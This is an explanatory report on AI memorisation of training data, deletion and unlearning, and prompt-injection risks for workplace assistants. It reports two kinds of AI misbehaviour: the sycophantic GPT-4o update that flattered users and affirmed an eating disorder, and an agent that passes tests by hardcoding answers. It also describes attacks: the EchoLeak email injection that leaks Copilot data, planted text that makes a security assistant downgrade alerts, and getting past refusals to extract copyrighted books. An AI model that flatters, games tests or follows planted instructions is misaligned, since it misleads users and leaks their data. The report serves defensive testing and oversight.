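GEMA, which licenses music in Germany for songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics, but they disagreed about what the models retained of them after training.

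The Munich Regional Court's judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), describes how GEMA's lawyers tested the models. They asked for the words of a song, then for its chorus or its first verse. Web search was off, so the models could not look up the answers. With GPT-4o, the lawyers used custom agents whose instructions described them as experts who could recite any lyric in full. These instructions may have made the model more likely to answer, but they did not contain the lyrics.

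The models reproduced large parts of five songs. For the other four, they mixed real lines with invented ones. When asked for "36 Grad", for example, the chatbot gave the 25-word chorus exactly and then made up a verse.

OpenAI argued that a user can provoke almost any output. To show this, it gave the chatbot 13 small puzzles, including another word for "without breath" and six times six. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this example helped GEMA, because OpenAI had to steer the model to the lyrics one word at a time, while GEMA had given little more than a title. They also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long and complex. That argument is very strong for a whole verse but weaker for "Männer", where the exact match was 15 words in four similar lines.

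### Why the court called the weights a copy

EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". In German case law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or with the help of a device. LG München I found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that people could perceive them using a chatbot and a screen.

OpenAI objected that its weights reflect patterns across all the training data, and that nobody can point to the part that holds a given song. The court compared the weights to MP3s, which are still copies even though they discard some of the recording, and to JPEGs, some of which scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. The judges did not think they had to settle how memorisation works, since the models could reproduce the lyrics.

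OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works in order to analyse them. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but held that it does not cover a copy that stays in the finished model, because that copy serves no further analysis. The judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works.

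The evidence in this case came from the model's behaviour. A reviewer who searched the model file for the chorus of "36 Grad" would have found only numbers, but under the court's reasoning that would not have mattered.

Legal scholars disagree about the result. Förster (2026) cites one who finds the reasoning essentially convincing and another, Peukert, who objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. Peukert's objection has some merit, because the weights that produce a chorus also help produce all the model's other output, and nobody can remove the song from them. But authors and customers mainly want to know whether the model can reproduce the lyrics, and in this case it did.

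OpenAI appealed the ruling to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, and MME (2026), a Swiss advisory firm, thinks the case could reach the EU Court of Justice. On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a news report from that day, says the Suno ruling can be challenged and the OpenAI case is still under appeal.

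### The English court started from a different finding

A week before the GEMA judgment, the High Court in London rejected a similar-sounding claim. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025).

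Getty's remaining claim was that Stability had unlawfully imported the model's weights into the UK, because making them there would have infringed Getty's copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). This claim required the model to be an "infringing copy". Justice Joanna Smith held that it was not, because such a model "does not store or reproduce any copyright works (and has never done so)" (Engadget, *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

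The two courts probably disagree less than the headlines suggested. The London judge found that the model in her case stored no works, while the Munich judges considered models that had reproduced some. Neither ruling supports a general claim that models do or do not contain their training data. A supplier who cites the Getty case to show that its own product retains nothing is assuming what an approver needs to test.

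The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the point of law "both novel and important" and finding that the appeal had a real prospect of success (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy even if it never contained an actual copy. It was due to put its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

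### How to measure memorisation

GEMA's method works when the tester knows what was in the training data and the model easily reproduces the text. A more sensitive method uses the model's output probabilities.

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every candidate. The tester feeds it the start of a passage and records the probability of each true next token. The chance that the model continues with the exact passage is the product of those probabilities:

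*p* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₖ

If the passage is 50 tokens long, roughly 35 to 40 English words, and every token has the same probability, a small change in that probability makes a huge difference to the probability of the whole passage.

| Probability of each token | Chance of all 50 | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | About 580 |
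| 0.87 | 0.09% | About 3,200 |
| 0.50 | About 1 in 10¹⁵ | Over 3 quadrillion |

The last column uses the arithmetic behind the 3/*n* rule, in which *n* independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.001, a tester who tries once will almost certainly not get the passage, but someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it.

Testers often make the model choose the most likely token every time, which gives the same answer on each run. This saves effort but can miss text the model has retained. If a passage has 50 tokens and the model gives 49 of them a probability of 1, but gives the remaining one 0.3 and a different token 0.6, this test will never produce the passage, while ordinary random sampling would produce it three times in ten.

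Exact matching also undercounts memorised text. The Munich court recognised lyrics surrounded by invented lines, and a confidential memo with one word changed is still a leak. But a model can complete a standard contract clause without having memorised any particular contract, so the tester needs a comparison, such as similar documents the model cannot have seen.

### Most books are safe, and a few are there in full

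*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 3,000 experiments that measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 models that anyone can download. The study found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the first few words were enough to extract nearly the entire book.

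An average memorisation rate would hide that exception. A supplier could truthfully report that its model memorises very little even if the model has memorised one customer's entire document.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimated how much a language model can memorise. They trained hundreds of small models on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could predict them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight.

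If that figure held for a model with 70 billion weights, its capacity would be about 250 billion bits, or 31 gigabytes, enough for some 70,000 novels as plain text. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had about 1.5 billion weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which would fill tens of terabytes, so the model must have lost the wording of nearly all of it. The Munich court, drawing on computer science research, gives repetition as the suspected reason some texts survive. A famous novel or song appears on many web pages, while a company's meeting transcript might appear once. The transcript is therefore less likely to be retained, but it still could be, particularly if the supplier fine-tunes a model on a small set of transcripts and passes over them several times.

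Commercial chatbots have safeguards meant to stop them from reciting protected text. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on the same Harry Potter book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced about 77% and 70% of it without any attempt to defeat their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% after the researchers got around its refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. All four models have since been superseded, but the results show that a model's refusal to recite a text is poor evidence that the text is absent from its weights.

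### Four places to delete from

Suppose an employee asks her company to delete everything the meeting assistant holds about a call where she discussed her salary. Her words may be in four places.

One place a system can retain information is the model's weights, if the supplier trained a model on the transcript. Another is user memory. Many assistants save notes such as "prefers to discuss pay in private" and add them to later conversations. The search index holds passages from the company's files, often with lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that the assistant can find them quickly. The provider's logs record what users typed and what the model answered.

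| Place | What a deletion request can achieve | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Keeps the transcript out of future training; an existing model keeps what it memorised until the supplier retrains or replaces it | Training settings with dates, and extraction tests on the customer's own text |
| **Stored user memory** | Removes the note, but the assistant may write it again if the original chat remains | An export of saved notes before and after, and a new conversation that asks about the subject |
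| **Search indexes** | Removes the passage and its numbers once the index updates | A search for a distinctive phrase after deletion, and the maximum delay before an update |
| **Provider logs** | Erases the record at the end of the retention period, unless a legal duty prevents it | The written schedule, including backups and exceptions, and records of completed deletions |

Ordinary software review can check the last three, but the usual mistake is to delete one copy and forget the others. In the GEMA case, LG München I noted that OpenAI saves registered users' chats on its servers, and it treated the lyrics in those chats as further copies. OpenAI also offered public links to chats, which search engines could index. Neither deleting saved chats nor retraining the model would remove the lyrics from both the chats and the weights.

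The order of deletion can also matter. If an engineer clears the search index but leaves the transcript in a shared folder, the next scheduled update will put the passage back in the index. An approver can test this by planting a transcript that contains an invented phrase, deleting the transcript through the normal procedure, and searching for the phrase a week later.

### When a court overrides the retention period

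OpenAI's stated practice was to erase deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those of chats that users had deleted. *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI over the use of its articles and wanted the logs as evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its journalism.

OpenAI had to preserve new logs until September 26, 2025. A person who deleted a conversation in June and expected it to be gone by July was therefore wrong, though she was not at fault and OpenAI had not lied about its policy. Most affected users had no part in the lawsuit.

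The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or business customers whose agreements provided for no retention. In November 2025 Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and the other plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The research on identifying people from ordinary text suggests that removing names offers only partial protection.

An approver should therefore read "30 days" as the supplier's plan and ask what could extend it. The approver can also reasonably ask for notice of any legal order that affects the company's data, where the law permits it. Having the supplier record less is a stronger protection, because a preservation order that stops deletion still cannot recover text that nobody logged. However, investigators may need those logs if the assistant later sends a damaging email.

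### When is a model anonymous?

European privacy law, including people's rights to have their data erased, may apply to a model itself if the model contains personal data, but it does not apply to an anonymous model. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out a test for anonymity in its Opinion 28/2024.

The Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Regulators have to decide case by case, and two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

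- that somebody could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, including by methods that rely on probabilities
- that somebody could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to

Regulators judge this by considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can ask how the developer selected and cleaned the data, what it did during training to limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks. A developer that cannot document its claim risks being found in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance.

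This behavioural test is good in principle because it covers deliberate attacks as well as accidental disclosure. Its weakness is that the Board gave no number for "insignificant". Suppose a model reveals a certain person's phone number once in a million suitable queries. An attacker would have about a 0.1% chance of getting the number in a thousand attempts and about a 63% chance in a million. Whether that risk is insignificant depends on how many attempts are realistic. The supplier of a hosted model can limit queries and block suspicious ones, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can make as many attempts as the hardware allows and read the probabilities directly.

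LG München I held that a text can be a copy even if it is difficult to retrieve, whereas the Board's privacy test depends mostly on that difficulty. A model could therefore contain a copy under copyright law and still count as anonymous. Anonymity also would not stop an assistant from working out that Dana is ill, because it would use her calendar, not its training data.

### Does unlearning remove the data?

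Retraining without the disputed text is the surest way to remove it from a model, but retraining is slow. OpenAI told the Munich court that training a new model takes six months. The judges cited this in refusing a transition period, since OpenAI had received GEMA's warning more than a year earlier.

Developers would like a cheaper method. In "unlearning", they train the existing model a little further so that it stops producing certain material, for example by penalising it whenever it predicts the unwanted text correctly. The result can look convincing, because the model no longer answers questions about the material and performs almost as well as before on everything else.

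In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearned knowledge was gone from the weights. They made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. The facts were independent, so learning one should not have helped with another. With the unlearning methods of the time, the models regained 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

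Routine processing can undo unlearning. Companies often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% after rounding to four bits. These methods change each weight only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning shifts a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and weights are then rounded to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.5.

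These experiments show that common methods hide information more than they erase it. The experiments don't prove that removal is impossible, and hiding has some value where attackers can reach a model only through a guarded chatbot. But a model's refusal to answer doesn't show that the supplier has deleted the information. The approver should ask for results from the exact version that customers will use, after any rounding of its weights, and for an attempt to restore the knowledge with a little further training.

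The company can also prepare its own test if it allows training on its calls. Before the first upload, it inserts an invented sentence containing a random eight-digit number into a few transcripts. There are 100 million such numbers, so a model that has never seen the sentence is unlikely to rank the right one near the top. After training, the supplier ranks all 100 million by the probability the model assigns them. If the planted number comes third, the model has retained it. If it still comes third after the supplier claims to have unlearned the transcripts, the deletion has failed. A rank of 40 million would be fairly good evidence that this sentence is gone, but weaker evidence that the model has lost a sentence that came up in every weekly meeting.

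## AI assistants that act: when authorised access produces an unauthorised result

Even if a company restricts which files its assistant may open and how long it keeps them, a stranger's email can make the assistant leak a confidential document. The cause is prompt injection, in which the model treats text it reads as an instruction. In 2025 security researchers showed that prompt injection could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024.

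### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot read

Copilot works inside Outlook, Teams, Word and other Microsoft programs. To answer a question, it searches the emails and files that the employee is allowed to open and gives the relevant passages to a language model. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out that even with this limit, Copilot can reach sensitive material.

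In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of a security company, found that an outsider could exploit this search by emailing an employee, even if the employee never opened the email. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the example of an email that mentions the company's guide to leaves of absence. If the employee later asked Copilot about leave, Copilot would find the email among the internal documents and follow its instructions. It could then pass the most sensitive information in its context, including files, messages and earlier chats, to a server outside the company. Copilot did not have permission to send email, but its answers could cause other software to contact that server.

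The flaw, which Aim Labs named EchoLeak, received a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to do anything, and disclosed the flaw on June 11. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anybody had exploited the flaw, but customers could not easily check this because a successful attack would have given the employee no visible sign. For about four months after the report to Microsoft, customers were using a vulnerable product that they had already approved.

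*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack it examines as the first known case of prompt injection that could steal data from an AI product in commercial use. But Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, describes the attack as an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products.

A conventional review would have found Copilot's access rights in order and several defences in place, including a classifier meant to detect prompt injection and a filter on Copilot's answers. The attack got past all of them. Reddy and Gujral, who worked from public information and ran no experiments, match each step of the attack to controls in NIST's catalogue, such as least privilege and limits on where information may flow. The catalogue therefore already listed suitable protections, but someone had to test them to find out whether they would withstand a carefully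 worded email.

The Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE's record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classifies it as "command injection", a category that long predates language models. Because a model cannot dependably tell instructions from data, blocking one route by which data can leave does not remove the model's tendency to follow instructions in documents. In June 2026 Microsoft published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), a record of another Copilot flaw that could disclose information to an outsider, and also classified that flaw as command injection.

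### Penetration without a break-in

A traditional penetration test succeeds when the testers get into something, such as an account, a server or a database, but an EchoLeak attacker would not have needed to get into any of these. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) therefore proposes a broader definition of success: "the feasible induction of AI-governed behavior that violates one or more operational objectives". An operational objective is something the organisation relies on the system to achieve or prevent. The testers must also state what they assume the attacker can see, reach and change (the threat model).

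The definition separates three layers:

- **Resources** are the computers, passwords, data stores, tools and model files.
- **Behaviour** is whatever the model shapes, including summaries, rankings, recommendations and actions taken through tools.
- **Objectives** are the results that the organisation needs, such as noticing a break-in quickly.

Conventional testers mostly attack resources such as servers, because whoever controls a server can usually control what it does. When a model reads outside material, an attacker may be able to change the model's behaviour without compromising any resource.

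Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate this with an invented assistant for a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up background information, recommends how serious each alert is and updates tickets. It needs human approval for destructive actions. Their six-step testing procedure applies to this assistant as follows.

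1. **Define the objective.** The assistant must not downgrade or close a serious incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.
2. **Map the behaviour that affects it.** This includes the severity rating, but also which evidence the assistant puts in its summary.
3. **Identify what the attacker can influence.** An outsider with no account can still choose the wording of a web page, file name or email header that the assistant will read while investigating.
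4. **Decide what counts as failure before testing.** Rating a serious incident below the level that triggers escalation counts, but a clumsy sentence does not.
5. **Run the scenario.** The testers first check that the assistant escalates a known serious incident. They then add the planted text and repeat the test many times.
6. **Report the whole chain.** The report connects what the attacker did to the assistant's behaviour and the resulting harm. It gives the number of trials, the model version and the tool permissions, and recommends a fix.

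In the example, the attacker uses a web page connected with the intrusion to tell automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms. The assistant reads the page, follows the instruction and downgrades a serious alert. An analyst may now respond too late, even though the attacker has not breached the security team's servers or stolen a password.

Much of this is ordinary penetration testing. Testers still state their assumptions, demonstrate a working attack, assess the damage and record enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. They also test the infrastructure, since a stolen password could give an attacker another way to change the assistant's behaviour.

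The definition also excludes many failures. If the assistant misjudges an alert when no one has interfered with it, that is a model quality fault, not a penetration. The distinction helps a security team decide who should fix the problem, but an approver has to consider both kinds of failure.

The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on good objectives, and specifications have always been hard to write. Somebody has to define "serious" and "sufficient evidence" well enough for two testers to agree on whether the assistant failed. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also report no measured results, so their assistant shows how a test could work but not how often real products would fail it.

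### Why findings become success rates

An exploit against ordinary software often works every time on the same version and configuration. But a model's response can vary between runs, with the order of the documents it reads, and with small differences in wording. Testers therefore need to report how often an attack works.

Suppose the security assistant downgrades a serious alert in 2 of 200 runs without the planted text and in 24 of 200 with it. The measured downgrade rate with the text is 12%, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 7.5% to 16.5%. Because the rate without the text is only 1%, most of the downgrades with it came from the attack and not from the assistant's ordinary mistakes.

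The seriousness of a 12% success rate depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker trying to steal a document needs only one success, and ten independent attempts would give a 72% chance of getting it. To hide an intrusion that sets off three alerts, an attacker needs the assistant to downgrade all three. If the results were independent, the chance would be 0.12³, or about 0.17%. But they may well be related, because the same web page could mislead the assistant about every alert.

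An average across different attacks can also mislead. If testers try 20 planted texts and 19 never work, but the last works 60% of the time, the average success rate is 3%. The report should give the rate for the most successful attack as well as the average. If none works, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate only for the texts the testers tried.

As in any risk assessment, Allahbakhsh and colleagues want severity ratings to combine the success rate with the consequences.

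### Agents that reach the same result in different ways

Some failures happen without an attacker. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuading the other side and one by threatening it. An evaluator who records only the discount cannot tell them apart. Behavioural scientists use the term equifinality when different processes lead to the same outcome, and Cherep and colleagues argue that it is a serious problem in testing AI agents.

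In one of their examples, two agents each have to fix a bug so that a program passes its tests. One writes special answers for the test cases, while the other repairs the underlying fault. Both programs pass, so the outcome measure is the same for both agents, even though they differ in the property the evaluator cares about, such as robustness. The evaluator therefore needs a further test that distinguishes the agents, such as examining the edits each one made or running the programs on new cases.

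Changing one feature of the environment while keeping the rest fixed can also reveal the difference. In earlier experiments, Cherep and colleagues altered the prices, ratings and nudges that shopping agents saw on web pages. The agents were far more sensitive to all of these than human shoppers were. An evaluator who checked only whether each agent bought a suitable product could have missed this sensitivity.

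The same approach would help the company that wants to approve the meeting assistant. Suppose two versions each send 100 correct follow-up emails after internal meetings. One checks whether each recipient is allowed to see the attached file, and the other sends it to everyone who joined the call. The test cannot distinguish them while all the participants are staff. If the tester adds a client to an otherwise identical meeting, the second version sends the client the internal price list.

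A company has reason to study how an agent gets its results, because the agent's method often determines what it will do in circumstances the company has not tested. Such circumstances are common in office work, where new participants, files and requests are normal. If a task never changes, the company has little reason to look beyond the results.

The harder objection is that this testing can take too many trials. If a tester varies just five features, each with two settings, the result is 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and running each one 300 times would take 9,600 trials. The tester therefore has to choose the variations most likely to matter, which requires knowledge of the workplace as well as the model.

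### Approving plans when nobody can list the actions

A more basic obstacle is that conventional risk assessment expects a full list of a system's activities before deployment, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (August 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent. Assessors will not sign off on behaviour they can't describe, so many agents never get past the experimental stage. The usual solution is to restrict an agent to a few predictable actions, but this also rules out many of the tasks that made a general agent attractive.

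Reid and colleagues suggest two alternatives, both as open questions. The organisation could approve the agent's plans instead of approving the agent once and for all. Or it could treat the agent like an apprentice and extend its responsibilities as evidence of good work accumulates. They add that the comparison is imperfect, because an organisation cannot punish an AI system or hold it accountable.

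Approving plans would let the reviewer judge a specific proposal, such as "find the project's latest budget and email it to the three department heads", without having to assess everything else the agent might do.

The number of plans can make it difficult to review them all. If staff give the agent 600 tasks a day and each plan takes a minute to check, the reviews take ten hours. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face constant approval requests begin to approve them by reflex. They recommend letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, limiting each reviewer's workload, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

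A plan that looks harmless can also go wrong. A Copilot user's request to summarise the leave policy would have produced a reasonable plan to search for relevant documents and write a summary. The trouble began when Copilot read the email. Plan approval would therefore need a way to keep the agent within the plan after it starts reading. Reid and colleagues describe one technique that could do this, in which the agent writes a short program to process the data instead of processing it directly. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers to unauthorised destinations.

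### One model, three sets of permissions

Much of an agent's risk comes from what the organisation connects it to. *The risk of an AI system*, a community post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, compares three uses of one model. If it summarises internal notes, an error mostly wastes time. If it ranks job applicants, an error can keep somebody from getting a job. If it can trigger payments, an error can lose money directly.

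The same is true of the meeting assistant's access to email. Suppose outsiders send the company 1,000 emails with planted instructions, the model follows 20 of them (2%), and staff catch 90% of the bad drafts they see. The model is the same in every row of this table.

| Permission | What a planted instruction could achieve | Leaks from 1,000 planted emails |
|---|---|---|
| **Read only** | A false or incomplete answer to the user | 0, if there is no other route out |
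| **Draft only** | A draft with a confidential attachment or the wrong recipient, which an employee may send | 2 |
| **Send** | An email that leaves before anyone sees it | 20 |

If the supplier retrained the model and halved the rate at which it follows planted instructions, the version with send rights would leak 10 documents. Restricting the original model to drafts would cut the number to 2. But if employees grew careless and missed half the bad drafts, the draft-only version would also leak 10. Its safety depends on how carefully employees check drafts, so the company needs to test the employees as well as the model.

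The "read only" row needs the most care. Copilot could not send email either, and that restriction might have looked sufficient on paper. An approver has to consider every way data can leave, including links, previews and connected services, as well as the "send" permission.

Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose one agent can read salary records but not send email, and another can send email but not read the records. If the first can ask the second to send something, together they can leak a salary. Separate reviews of the two agents could easily miss this. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing an agent's permissions each time it delegates a task, and checking authority again before each sensitive action.

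### Do permission limits do more than behavioural tests?

Willison attributes leaks like EchoLeak to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak, however badly the model behaves. Reddy and Gujral similarly note that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had never used emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects.

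An ordinary reviewer can check a limit on the assistant's permissions in the settings, and the limit applies even to attacks nobody has thought of yet. A behavioural test covers only the attacks the testers tried, on the model version they had. For an organisation with little money for testing, removing unnecessary permissions is almost certainly the best first step.

The limits make Copilot less useful. If it ignored all outside email, it could not tell an employee what a customer had asked for. Reddy and Gujral suggest using internal sources by default and adding outside ones only when the user requests them, so that Copilot can still answer such questions with less exposure to outside content. An employee who asks for outside email would still need other protection.

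Permissions also help least when the harmful action is part of the assistant's job. The security team could, and probably should, stop its assistant from changing tickets. But the assistant could still rate a serious alert as harmless, and a busy analyst might believe it. The team cannot stop it from recommending severities without losing most of the assistant's value. Even an assistant that can only read and answer may do harm by changing what its users believe.

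Testing also shows whether the limits work. Copilot's designers had restricted where it could send data, but researchers using a planted email discovered that the restriction failed. An approver could therefore first remove every permission the task does not need, then attack the finished product to look for ways for data to leave that the settings do not show. The remaining tests can focus on the actions the assistant must still be able to take. For the security assistant, that means measuring how often planted text changes its severity ratings, and how often analysts notice the change when they can also see the original alert.

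## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a release that passed its tests and flattered its users

A chatbot can influence people through what it tells them, even without using any tools. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas. OpenAI had tested the update before release, and most of the results were good.

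This behaviour is called sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article about the update, describes it as excessive agreement with a user's views, even when they are false, unethical or harmful. It cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, wrote of embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". Sycophancy is different from a friendly tone, since a chatbot can be kind to this user without celebrating the hunger.

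OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison found it "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the training and the decision to release in much more detail.

### How the training changed

OpenAI started its GPT-4o updates from a model that had already learned to predict text. The company trained it on examples of ideal answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. How much weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the finished model behaves.

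The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI examined it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

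Suppose, for example, that a user describes a poor business plan and the model could give either a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Two proposed changes would each move 15% of the total weight from the main signal to user approval.

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
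|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 15% (either change alone) | 0.74 | 0.645 |
| 30% (both changes) | 0.68 | 0.69 |

A developer who tested each of the two changes alone would see the candid answer win and miss that the flattering answer wins when the changes are combined. For much the same reason, the FDA asks medical device makers to assess the combined effect of their changes.

### Why the release went ahead

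OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, and the results were generally good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also included questions about subjects like suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares the reactions of groups given different versions, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

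Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff spend time talking to the new model, a step they informally call "vibe checks". Some said this model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their doubts against good test scores. It released the update because trial users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

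The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison compared the second post-mortem to a good report on a software outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". Engineers can trace most outages to a broken component, but OpenAI's account of this failure mentions no coding error or intruder. The training process rewarded the answers that its signals scored highly, so a code reviewer could have confirmed that every line worked as intended. A digital signature on the model file would also have been valid. Ordinary software practice did help with the repair, because OpenAI had kept the earlier version and could restore it.

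### The missing test

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

More trial users would probably not have helped. Suppose that when people say they plan to stop taking their medication, the old model urges caution and gets a thumbs-up 30% of the time, while the new one praises the plan and gets a thumbs-up 80% of the time. The trial would score the dangerous answers as an improvement, and adding users would only make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

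A test of sycophancy needs a measure that does not depend on whether the user was pleased. One option is to describe the same quarrel to the model twice, once from each person's side, and ask each time who was in the right. A model that fully supports whoever is speaking will give contradictory answers, and the tester can detect the contradiction without knowing who was right.

Suppose the current model sides with both people in 20 of 200 quarrels (10%), and the update does so in 70 (35%). The increase is 25 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 17 to 33 points. If OpenAI had decided beforehand to reject any update that raised the rate by more than five points, it would have rejected this one. The test would miss other kinds of sycophancy, such as praise for bad poetry or support for a delusion, so a developer would need several tests like it.

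The company considering the meeting assistant could run a simpler version by asking it why a client liked a proposal, then asking in a new conversation why the client disliked it. If the assistant accepts both premises about the same call, it will give managers whichever account they already believe.

OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and its release notes included too little about what had changed. An organisation that had tested ChatGPT in March would therefore have had little reason to test it again in the last week of April.

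### What OpenAI promised, and how it reviewed models in 2026

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a release, as it already did with other safety risks. This would apply even when the evidence was indirect or consisted of testers' impressions, and even if the A/B test results looked good. OpenAI was also adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

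On November 18, 2026, OpenAI described its current system in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model now passes through three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to the public. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

| | April 2025 | Promised in May 2025 | Described in November 2026 |
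|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests of behaviour** | Tests for deception and made-up facts mostly tracked progress; no release test measured sycophancy | Deception, made-up facts, unreliability and personality problems can all block a release | Tests of whether the model behaves as intended before staff use, and more tests before public release |
| **Early users** | A small A/B test | An optional "alpha" phase for some releases | Staff use the model in their daily work first |
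| **Doubts about a model** | Good scores outweighed testers' impressions | Testers' impressions can outweigh good scores | Reviewers can hold a model back if the evidence falls short |
| **Information for outsiders** | No proactive announcement | Announcements that include known limitations | Published test results, and outside testing of the most capable models |

The reviews have had some effect. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, among other models, because its safety work was not finished, according to EconoTimes.

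The company also wants to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose, with evidence for each claim. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing reinforcement learning on any frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because a more capable model can behave in ways that are hard to anticipate.

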